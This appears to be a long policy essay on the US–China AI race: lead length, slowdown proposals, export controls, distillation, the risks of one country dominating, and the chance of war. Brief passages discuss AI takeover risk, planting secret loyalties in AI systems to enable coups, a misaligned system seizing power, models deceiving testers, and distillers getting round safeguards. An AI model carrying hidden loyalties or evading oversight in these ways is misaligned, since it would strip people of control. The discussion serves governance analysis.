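These figures assume that the leader uses its entire lead, which would leave the two countries level just as AI was becoming more dangerous. A cautious leader would keep some of the lead in reserve. With a reserve of three months and no copying, a four-month lead leaves one usable month, a 12-month lead leaves nine and a 24-month lead leaves 21. A lead six times as long, 24 months instead of four, therefore gives the leader 21 times as much usable time.

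The United States would need a reserve partly because nobody knows exactly how long its lead is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the usual estimate, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An essay on how a government might prepare to slow AI down, *the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, lists the size of the lead among the first things a president would probably ask about in an emergency.

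ChinaTalk also estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without the help they get from following them. That help includes distillation, but a follower can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, use methods that others have already tested, or steal secrets. The table's method gives a similar result, since a seven-month lead gives the leader 14 months when half of the follower's progress is copied.

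This creates a problem for Anthropic's plan, because ending distillation might add little to the time American developers could spend going slowly. If Chinese developers could no longer copy American advances, the lead might grow from seven months to about 13. But they would also no longer slow down when American developers did, so the longer lead would let American developers go slowly for only about 13 months, roughly as long as the shorter one did. Ending distillation would still delay the spread of dangerous capabilities.

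The table probably overstates the benefit of copying in the first months of a slowdown, because Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on the market. The benefit would also shrink as China caught up and had less left to copy. Even so, according to ChinaTalk, a slowdown would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States has room to slow down, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI does more of the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so a country with more compute might quickly make up for a slowdown. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If American compute were split equally among five companies, each would have less than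 twice as much as a unified Chinese project.

### Is that enough time?

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of capable AI from models that weak. He describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight. A lead of 12 to 24 months would provide about the time he says he needs, but today's lead would provide it only if Chinese progress also slowed.

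Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more worried. In response to an earlier essay by Amodei, he estimated a roughly 20% chance that AI would take over even if Anthropic had a three-month lead. He thought the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, used well for safety. These figures are one researcher's judgement. They also refer to Anthropic's lead over all its competitors, so they don't show how much a longer American lead over China would reduce the risk.

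Greenblatt also points out that progress may be fastest when developers most need to slow down. If AI has automated AI research by then, cutting the compute for that research to a fifth or a tenth might not give them much more time. Capabilities could then make a much larger and more dangerous jump during a lead that sounds long in 2026.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, the AI Futures Project, says he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He considers the American lead "nowhere near that long" and concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. On this view, a 24-month lead would help but still be much too short.

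Lifland also estimates the effects of smaller measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. In Lifland's model, such a rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day waiting period, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it kept the rule throughout. Postponing a model's main training run by six weeks while other research continued would produce a delay of only two or three days.

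These estimates are very uncertain, and the one for the longer waiting period generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Still, they suggest that a short lead isn't currently the main obstacle to restraint. A lead of six to eight months already covers the estimated delays from a 60- to 90-day waiting period, though the longest delay would use up most of that lead. The United States would need a longer lead mainly for the much slower development that Lifland thinks is necessary.

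### Would American companies slow down?

A company that slows down alone can use only its lead over its closest competitor. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, and both are about two years ahead of China. If only Anthropic slows down, it can delay by only two months before OpenAI catches up. American developers can use the two-year lead over China only if they all slow down.

Amodei recognises this in his plan, where he asks developers in democracies to agree on limits. But companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he wants an exemption so they can agree on the rate of progress. He also says some forms of coordination would need government support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan,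 while President Trump rejected a slowdown.

Trump wants to protect the American lead rather than use it to slow down. The US was probably at least six months ahead in September, and he still argued that slowing down would help China. Leavy agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026). A longer lead would weaken this argument, but neither has said how long a lead they would need before accepting a slowdown. Chinese models have trailed by as much as 14 months at times since 2023, and American developers did not use that lead to slow down. Amodei thinks there was little point in slowing the weak models of 2023, which may excuse some of this.

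Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States could adopt safety measures without losing the race, because it has about 10 times as much compute as China. If so, waiting for a longer lead before regulating American companies would be a mistake.

Anthropic believes that one careful company near the front can influence the rest. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company attracts staff and customers by being responsible and others copy it. He says the approach works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is not worthwhile if the best safety practices are still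 inadequate.

Whether a longer American lead would make AI safer depends on more than how far behind China is. Anthropic, for example, promises in its safety policy to delay when it has a significant lead, but that promise wouldn't apply if Chinese developers fell two years behind while OpenAI and Google stayed close. A law that bound every American developer would do more to turn the national lead into time for safety work.

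### Can export controls lengthen the lead?

Anthropic thinks chips matter most. Chhabra told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei expects chip restrictions, measures against smuggling and better security at AI companies to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

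The Institute for Progress estimates that, without distillation, having 16 times as much compute as China is worth a lead of about 13 months. As a rough guide, if each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a 12-month lead would require about 13 times as much compute as China has, and a 24-month lead about 170 times as much. Anthropic cites an estimate that the US would have 11 times as much after tighter restrictions, which would imply a lead of about 11 months.

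The lower end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if American companies can stop distillation, but chips alone probably would not produce a 24-month lead. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds, because more chips allow more experiments and better AI helps build its successors. The lead could then grow faster than past trends suggest, but in that case American AI would also be advancing very quickly, which Amodei wants to prevent.

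Stopping distillation is hard too. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests new safeguards, such as hiding a model's full reasoning, have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The company still expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding agents are especially exposed because customers can see their actions, which Chinese developers can train on even without the reasoning. In one campaign disclosed in September, Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges, mostly aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

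Critics of export controls often argue that they push China to make its own chips sooner. Anthropic replies that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. It also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, though that executive has an obvious reason to want the imports. The controls may still have increased demand for Chinese chips, since Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy more from Huawei.

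Chinese developers can also learn to do more with fewer chips. Kumari relays a Fortune report that Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one measuring platform for around a fifth of the cost of American models. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect developers with less compute to find better methods faster. American companies can adopt methods that Chinese developers publish, so greater efficiency may not close the gap.

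Whether the controls are worth this risk depends largely on when dangerous AI arrives. If the most dangerous systems arrive within about five years, a temporary chip shortage in China could lengthen the American lead when it matters most. If they arrive in 15 years, China might have its own advanced chip industry by then, and the United States would have lost much of its influence over the supply. Amodei's support for the controls is consistent with his forecast that the dangers will come soon, but someone who expects slower progress has less reason to accept the risk.

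### Beijing's replies

The first Chinese replies to Amodei's September essay focused on the chip controls that came with the AI slowdown he proposed. The Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, and the Commerce Ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Commerce Ministry treated a company executive's essay as evidence of American policy, though Trump rejected the slowdown the same day. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and complained that Amodei's talk of global security came with measures to contain China.

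Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers who made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation but openly wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. The Korea Times quotes Lizzi Lee, a researcher at the Asia Society in the United States, who similarly asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to the compute behind frontier models.

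State media have an interest in portraying export controls as aggression, and these replies aren't evidence that the essay changed Chinese policy. Washington had already been restricting chips for almost four years. But hostility matters even if Beijing exaggerates it, because it can cancel the benefit of a longer lead in the D/e model.

The New Indian Express uses a race model by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and at the Future of Life Institute to criticise Amodei's plan. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. Amodei wants to prevent this by restricting chips, but the newspaper says the sprint in the model ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips. But the size of the gap is one of the model's inputs, so restrictions could still affect whether the laggard thinks it can overtake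 the leader. The newspaper also argues that Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins" makes an agreement less likely, because both sides will race harder if they believe the winner takes everything.

Other critics think that seeking a large lead intensifies the race it is meant to make safer. Bauschard writes that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American efforts to hold China back also obstruct a global framework for AI safety. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that people may lose control of AI, but he assumes it will obey the Chinese government when he describes how China could use it to dominate democracies. The two fears are compatible, since some systems may obey while others don't. But if the main danger is that nobody can control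 the most advanced AI, a country gains little by building it first.

Export controls may also make Chinese developers less careful, by leaving them less compute for testing and perhaps by putting them further behind. But the models they build with fewer chips should be less capable and therefore able to do less harm. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger. Exempting compute used only for safety tests would help in theory, but American officials would need a way to make sure Chinese companies didn't use it for training.

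Better security at American companies would protect the lead with less risk of provoking China than chip controls, because it would not deny China anything it can now buy legally. Greenblatt thinks the most capable attackers could easily steal these companies' models, and a thief who copied a model's weights would erase the lead in that model at once. Amodei's plan includes measures against such theft, which would also make it harder for criminals to get the models.

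## Is the world safer if one country dominates AI, and does it matter which?

If one country dominated AI, fewer developers could cause a disaster, and one government could slow them all down. But no other country could check that government, or a small group that seized control of it. Chinese dominance would probably be worse than American dominance, because American leaders face more limits on their power than the Chinese Communist Party does. Advanced AI could weaken those limits, and the American advantage would shrink if it did.

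### Do fewer developers mean less risk?

Suppose a single developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With two developers, each with an independent 6% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%. At 5% each, it would be 9.8%. Two developers are therefore safer than one only if each has roughly half the risk of a single developer. Competition is more likely to raise each developer's risk than to halve it, and even if both stayed at 10%, the total would be 19%.

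In practice, the developers' risks are not independent. The leading developers use similar methods and much of the same training data, and Chinese developers also train on the outputs of American models, so a hidden flaw in one system may well exist in the others. If two developers, each with a 6% risk, failed in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk would be only 6%. An accident at one company can also change the risk at another, for instance by leading it to take more precautions.

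American dominance would still leave several developers. If five American companies each had an independent risk of 2%, their combined risk would be 9.6%. Three Chinese companies with the same risk would raise the total to 14.9%. Removing the Chinese companies would eliminate about a third of that risk, and the rest would come from companies the US government can already regulate.

Having more developers also creates more chances for one of them to make a bad decision. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. If each developer had an independent 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one would release it would be 41% with five developers and 57% with eight.

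Beating China would not end this problem. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A dominant country would then have to police computers all over the world.

### Would a single authority be more cautious?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) mentions singletons in describing the "dominance doctrine", the plan to win an AI race and use the advantage to neutralise all opponents. A singleton could pause AI development without fear that a rival would overtake it.

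A dominant country would also have to want to pause. President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and if a dominant government underestimated the danger, its mistake would put the whole world at risk. With several centres of power, one of them might judge the danger correctly, but its caution would prevent only its own accidents. An uncontrolled AI built by a reckless government could still harm people everywhere.

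### What can a rival prevent?

If China also builds good AI models, other countries don't have to depend on American ones. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a foreign company that had built its business on that model would have needed another supplier. If every good supplier were American, Washington could win almost any dispute by threatening to cut off access. Open Chinese models weaken that threat because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

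Chinese officials make a similar argument. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has an interest in saying so while it is behind, and Li's warning doesn't show how China would behave if it led.

Rivals limit what a government does abroad much more than what it does at home. During the Cold War, American power limited what the Soviet Union could do in Western Europe, but it did little for people in Soviet prison camps. A foreign threat can even give a government an excuse for repression, as when China's minister of state security cited American AI models to argue for tighter control.

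Several centres could also try different approaches to safety, so that one might succeed where another failed. China relies more on registration and state testing, while American companies rely more on their own frameworks. But these approaches differ less than they seem to, because developers in both countries build much the same kind of system. Each country would also benefit from the other's discoveries only if they were shared.

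Experts disagree about whether a close contest is dangerous in itself. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes papers on both sides. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that rapid competition makes developers cut corners and could lead to accidents, misuse or violent conflict. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the main danger is miscalculation during a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is. She suggests that faster development could increase stability by shortening that period. Her argument depends on AGI's arrival ending the uncertainty, but governments might still disagree about what it could do.

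### Can a lead of months become dominance?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but its opponents' technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. He expects billions of automated scientists to achieve decades of military progress very quickly. If they did 30 years' work in one year, an eight-month lead would amount to 20 years of progress.

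However, a better weapon design can't help win battles until someone builds the weapon. Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow the effects of AI considerably. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq lacked.

A country might instead become dominant through economic growth, without attacking anyone. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that if growth kept speeding up after AGI, the leader could keep pulling ahead and eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

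How much a lead matters depends on how fast economies grow. If two economies follow exactly the same path seven months apart, and both grow by 3% a year, the leader is less than 2% larger. If they double in size every year, it is about 50% larger. If they double every month, it is 128 times as large and produces more than 99% of their combined output. A lead that hardly matters at normal growth rates could therefore become overwhelming, provided that such fast growth is physically possible and the follower learns nothing from the leader.

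Forethought concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world "only if it was trying hard to do so". A leader that traded freely and let others use its technology would presumably share much of the growth with them. Dominance would then depend partly on what the leading government chose to do, which makes its intentions more important.

RAND describes the more conventional view that early leads erode because rivals can invest and imitate, so the main uncertainty is how quickly they catch up. The alternative view is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench its position. Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones since 2023, which fits the first view, but for most of that time AI had not yet automated its own development.

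### Seizing power inside the leading country

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also questions whether a country that won an AI race could stay stable. Whoever controlled a superintelligent system might be able to overthrow the country's political and military authorities almost immediately, in what the paper calls a "snap coup". If that country dominated the world, the coup would also give them power over other countries.

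Concentrated power does not automatically lead to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a convincing account of how it could lead there must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The most plausible explanation is that AI would let rulers rely on fewer people. Today, a president who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and many of them may refuse.

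In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, and parliament voted against it less than three hours later. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it said parliament had been able to vote so quickly partly because soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly. Drones and software under the president's command would have carried out the same orders without hesitation unless somebody had designed them to refuse.

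*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), also published by Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person. Someone who helps build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty, which might remain after a government or army adopts the system. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or hack their opponents. The first is the most obvious danger from an elected leader, and the other two could also be open to company executives.

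In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add economic routes to dominance. A company or country with a temporary advantage could file patents on an enormous scale, or influence regulation to keep its position permanently. They also note that an automated army would be an unusually attractive target for a cyberattack, because the attacker could take control of it as well as disable it.

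A coup of this kind could also make loss of control more likely. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, and couldn't easily use other people to supervise it. A misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would then have a good opportunity to take power for itself. People who worry about dictators and people who worry about uncontrolled AI therefore share some reasons to oppose giving one person sole command of a powerful system.

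The remedies in Forethought's paper include checking AI systems for secret loyalties, requiring military and government systems to obey the law, and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable AI. A government could adopt all of these and still lead the world. But fear of China makes some of them harder to defend politically, since a secret national project under presidential control may look like the fastest way to win. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They are responding to Aschenbrenner, who wants American leadership partly to prevent permanent totalitarian rule.

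None of this has happened yet, and no experiment can show how likely it is. The evidence is that coups have often depended on many people cooperating, and that AI can already do some of those people's work. How fully it could replace soldiers, officials and engineers is still a matter of judgement.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, rejects the whole strategy of democratic dominance. *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024) responds to an essay in which Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying its adversaries chips. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure its rivals and offer them access to AI's benefits, until they found it better to stop competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

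Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He also argues that an entente would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

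He would let companies develop "tool AI" (controllable systems for specific purposes such as medicine or driving) but would stop them from deploying AGI until they could prove it safe. Regulators would ask for numerical guarantees, as they do for jet engines, whose chance of failure must be below 0.0001% per hour of flight. For the most dangerous systems, the standards would cover development as well as release. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, as both did for aircraft and medicines, and only then to coordinate them.

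The proposal has two weaknesses. A country that adopts AI safety standards might fear that a rival will conquer it with less safe AI, a fear that aircraft standards don't raise. It is also hard to say which systems count as tools, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks in many fields, and a specialised surveillance system could help a dictator even if it never escaped human control. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so his opposition to racing is to be expected.

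His main premise, that nobody will be able to control AGI in time, looks more plausible after the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. But people stopped the agents involved. Amodei accepts that loss of control is possible but believes careful developers can prevent it, and much of their disagreement is about how likely prevention is.

### How much risk would American leadership justify?

Suppose you value a future under American leadership at 1, a future under Chinese leadership at 0.5 and loss of control at 0. If Chinese leadership carries a 20% risk of loss of control, its expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. American leadership is then the better choice as long as its own risk of loss of control is below 60%. But if you value a Chinese-led future at 0.9, its expected value is 0.72, and American leadership is better only if its risk is below 28%.

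The political comparison therefore affects how much danger someone should accept to beat China, but it matters less if neither country is likely to keep control of AI. If the risk of losing control is 90% in both, American leadership is worth 0.1 and Chinese leadership 0.05, so reducing the risk would do much more good than changing the leader.

A contributor to the forum debate *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that policies such as export controls usually affect only how soon China reaches AGI after the United States does, perhaps three to six months later or six to 12. Even someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be terrible should therefore ask how much a given policy reduces its likelihood.

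### The case against Chinese leadership

The Chinese state already uses AI for repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six systems, including the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing system in the Xinjiang region. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that the platform combined data about residents, many of them Uyghur Muslims, and flagged people to the police for behaviour such as using too much electricity. Officers then had to investigate them. More capable AI could do much of the officers' work and make it affordable to watch everyone in the country as closely.

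China's rulers also face fewer limits than America's. In 2018, China's legislature voted by 2,958 to two to abolish the limit on presidential terms, which let Xi Jinping stay in office indefinitely. The courts and newspapers answer to the Communist Party. In the United States, voters took Congress away from the president's party in November 2026, and a federal judge ruled the administration's ban on Anthropic illegal. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to win such a case against the party.

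Many people's greatest fear is that authoritarian rule could become permanent. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or the public rebelled. AI could identify plotters early and replace disloyal soldiers, and might even settle the succession by continuing to follow a dead ruler's instructions. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make some non-democratic regimes more stable. If such a regime also dominated the world, no foreign country could put pressure on it or shelter its opponents.

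A related concern is that Chinese systems would spread the Chinese Communist Party's values. Drexel notes that Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and that Chinese "smart city" projects are spreading surveillance systems through developing countries. He worries that cheap Chinese systems could outcompete American ones that are only slightly better. But a country that buys a Chinese camera network doesn't have to use it as Beijing would, and China's influence through such exports depends more on sales than on having the best model.

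Open societies may also be better at correcting moral mistakes. Campaigners in democracies have persuaded majorities to extend rights to people whom earlier majorities ignored, and such debates may matter even more if AI lets one generation make decisions that bind later generations for a long time. Taiwan shows that Chinese culture is compatible with democracy, so this argument is about the Communist Party.

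Some supporters of American leadership add that far fewer people in China work on preventing loss of control. The difference is probably real, but it partly reflects America's lead in AI research generally. Andrew Yao, a Chinese scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, joined Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton in a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. This counts against the doubt, raised in the forum debate, that any Chinese scientist as prominent as Bengio or Hinton has warned about loss of control.

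### American institutions can fail too

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, at ten stages from the original idea to later oversight. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected significant differences between the two. Police and other authorities reused administrative data collected for other purposes, human overseers often failed to do their job, and some systems recorded traits that identify minorities.

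Systems under executive authority often escaped formal oversight, especially in the army and security services. When several companies and agencies shared a system, it was also harder to hold any of them responsible. The American example is Flock Safety's network of licence-plate readers, a commercial product that local police forces buy.

The study shows that a country can build the tools for repression while it is still a democracy, so a later government would not have to start from nothing. It does not show that the six countries are equally repressive, because the researchers deliberately chose systems that could serve authoritarian ends and treated them as comparable whatever their scale or purpose. A Dutch welfare check and the policing of Xinjiang can share a design flaw and still do very different amounts of harm.

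Drexel wants America to beat China but doubts that American AI reliably promotes American values. He argues that deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that amplify extreme content may weaken democracy more than American companies' stated principles support it. He also notes that American companies helped build China's surveillance state. He proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should look like, which implies that a technical lead alone would not ensure that AI promotes American values.

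Checks on the American government are under strain, as the ban on Anthropic showed, but they still work while the government depends on human employees. Nobody knows how well they would work if it could automate its police and army.

### Could Beijing stop a dangerous project sooner?

The Chinese Communist Party might be quicker to stop an AI that threatened to escape control, because it is determined to keep power and would see a system more capable than its own officials as a political threat. Chinese regulators can also close a company without waiting for a court. An American president might be slower to act against a famous company with powerful investors.

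There is some evidence that Beijing puts other goals ahead of rapid AI progress. To protect Chinese chipmakers, it has resisted purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, even after Washington agreed to allow them. It has also publicised court rulings in favour of workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI. These decisions may slow Chinese AI, but they concern industrial independence and jobs. They do not show that Beijing would give up a powerful model because it might escape control.

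The party would also have to hear about the danger in time. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19. An engineer who found that a prestigious national model was deceiving its testers might expect similar treatment, and a manager might prefer to report a superficial fix. American employees can take their concerns to journalists, courts or members of Congress, though that doesn't guarantee anyone will act.

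China is better placed to deal with a danger its leaders already understand, since they only need to give an order, but the United States is better placed if the first people to see the danger are junior staff whom their superiors would rather ignore. The second situation seems more likely at first because AI systems can conceal their behaviour. If China took the lead in AI, it would also probably start with a narrow one, since it is now behind, and the two countries would then race with little time for caution. State control could reduce competition among Chinese companies, but not between China and the United States.

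### What would change for everyone else?

The writer who opened the forum debate is a citizen of neither country and asks what life would be like for non-citizens if either country dominated AI. American elections may restrain the president, but Kenyans and Indonesians can't vote in them. According to Gallup, both countries have a negative net approval rating worldwide, so many people would presumably prefer that neither dominated.

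For people far from both countries, how each one acts abroad may matter more than how free its own citizens are. The United States has fought many more wars abroad in recent decades, while China has mostly used trade and loans to gain influence. People in Taiwan or the Philippines have reason to see China differently. American power may also have helped restrain China, in which case China's past behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do if it dominated. Past behaviour is a poor guide for the United States too, because its allies have so far had some ability to bargain with it.

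Contributors to the debate also disagree about which country would share AI's wealth more fairly. One expects China to do better, because the gains from American productivity have gone largely to the rich while ordinary wages stagnated. Another replies that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American voters would have several chances to change course as AI transformed the economy. Both arguments are about how a government treats its own people, so neither reassures people in other countries much.

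Countries that build no frontier AI could do badly whichever country leads. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, the policy researcher Anton Leicht says he expects most of these countries, by default, to bear the risks of AI and miss out on its benefits. They would be exposed to AI-enabled crime and lost jobs while the profits and the important decisions stayed elsewhere. Being able to choose between suppliers, or to act together, may be worth more to them than having their preferred superpower in charge.

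### Four outcomes compared

The table compares American dominance, Chinese dominance, a close contest, and a negotiated balance in which neither country dominates and each accepts limits the other can check. "Evidence" means governments or companies have already behaved as described. "Argued" means the claim rests on models, analogies or judgement. Only the close contest resembles the present, so most claims about the other outcomes are "Argued".

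| Outcome | Loss of control | Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Abuse of power | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American dominance | Lower if Washington used its position to slow development (argued), which it currently refuses to do (evidence) | Probably lower if the best models stayed closed (argued) | Courts and elections still restrain leaders (evidence), but a coup could give a few people global power (argued) | China might act before the gap became permanent (argued) |
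| Chinese dominance | Beijing can stop companies quickly but has punished people who gave early warnings (evidence); the net effect is unclear | Depends on whether developers kept publishing weights (argued); Chinese models now resist attack poorly (evidence) | Probably the worst outcome: automated repression exists (evidence) and could become permanent (argued) | The United States might act before the gap became permanent (argued) |
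| Close contest | Probably higher, because rivals discourage caution (argued, with some evidence from companies' policies) | Higher, because more developers release capable models (some evidence) | Each country limits the other abroad but not at home (argued, with evidence from the Cold War) | Experts disagree about whether a long contest or a fast one is more dangerous (argued) |
| Negotiated balance | Probably the lowest, if each side could check the other's compliance (argued) | Lower if the agreement covered the release of dangerous models (argued) | Neither country could dominate others, but both could still repress their own citizens (argued) | Lower while the agreement held, higher if one side suspected cheating (argued) |

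## Could the rivalry lead to a war or crisis over AI?

A deliberate attack by the United States or China on the other's AI programme is possible but unlikely, because both countries have nuclear weapons. A crisis over something else, such as Taiwan, is probably the greater danger, since AI could leave leaders with less time to decide and worse information. No two great powers have fought over AI, so most arguments rely on comparisons with nuclear weapons.

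War is one of three risks that Rendall and colleagues see in a race to superintelligence. The others are that the rival wins and that nobody can control what the winner builds. Reducing one of these risks can increase another. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction have little reason to bomb a rival's data centres, but also little reason to worry about losing control of their own AI. If they start to take it seriously, they may become more careful with their own AI and more willing to attack their rival's. Rendall and colleagues accept that advanced AI could also make war less likely, for instance by helping governments monitor arms-control agreements.

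### Striking before the rival gets ahead

A country launches a preventive attack when it would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the Perry World House collection, lists possible targets in an AI programme, including data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models and the people who build them. The methods range from covert hacking to missile strikes.

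Governments have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives three examples: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Of the three targets, only North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and the United States acted against it covertly. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test, but decided against it. These cases are good evidence that fear of a rival's technology can lead to sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it would lead to an open attack on a nuclear power.

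A simple calculation shows when sabotage might tempt a government. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that its rival's project will lead to dominance, and that sabotage would remove a share s of that danger. Sabotage also has a probability w of starting a major war, which the government considers k times as bad as being dominated. Leaving aside other costs, sabotage looks worthwhile when

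p × s > k × w.

If k is 5 and s is 0.5, a government that puts its rival's chance of dominance at 20% would find sabotage worthwhile only if the chance of war was below 2%. If it became 90% sure that the rival was about to win, it would accept a chance of war of up to 9%. If sabotage would only cause a delay, so that s is 0.1, the limit would be 1.8% even at 90% certainty. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the temptation to sabotage would be strongest late in a race, when a breakthrough looked close.

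Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might do so again if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. Mueller points out that China may not want to stop American progress. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work and try to put it to use faster than they do, in which case an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy.

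### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The fear of dominance is strongest if AI could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. James Fearon, a political scientist who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, thinks this very unlikely. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at about the same time. The plan would have thousands of steps, and nobody could test it under real conditions. The defender could add decoys or move its weapons at random, which even a superintelligence could not predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop someone from smuggling in a bomb by sea.

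If Fearon is right, the country that comes second in AI can still protect itself from invasion, as North Korea does against much richer enemies, so it would have much less reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare making such predictions to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

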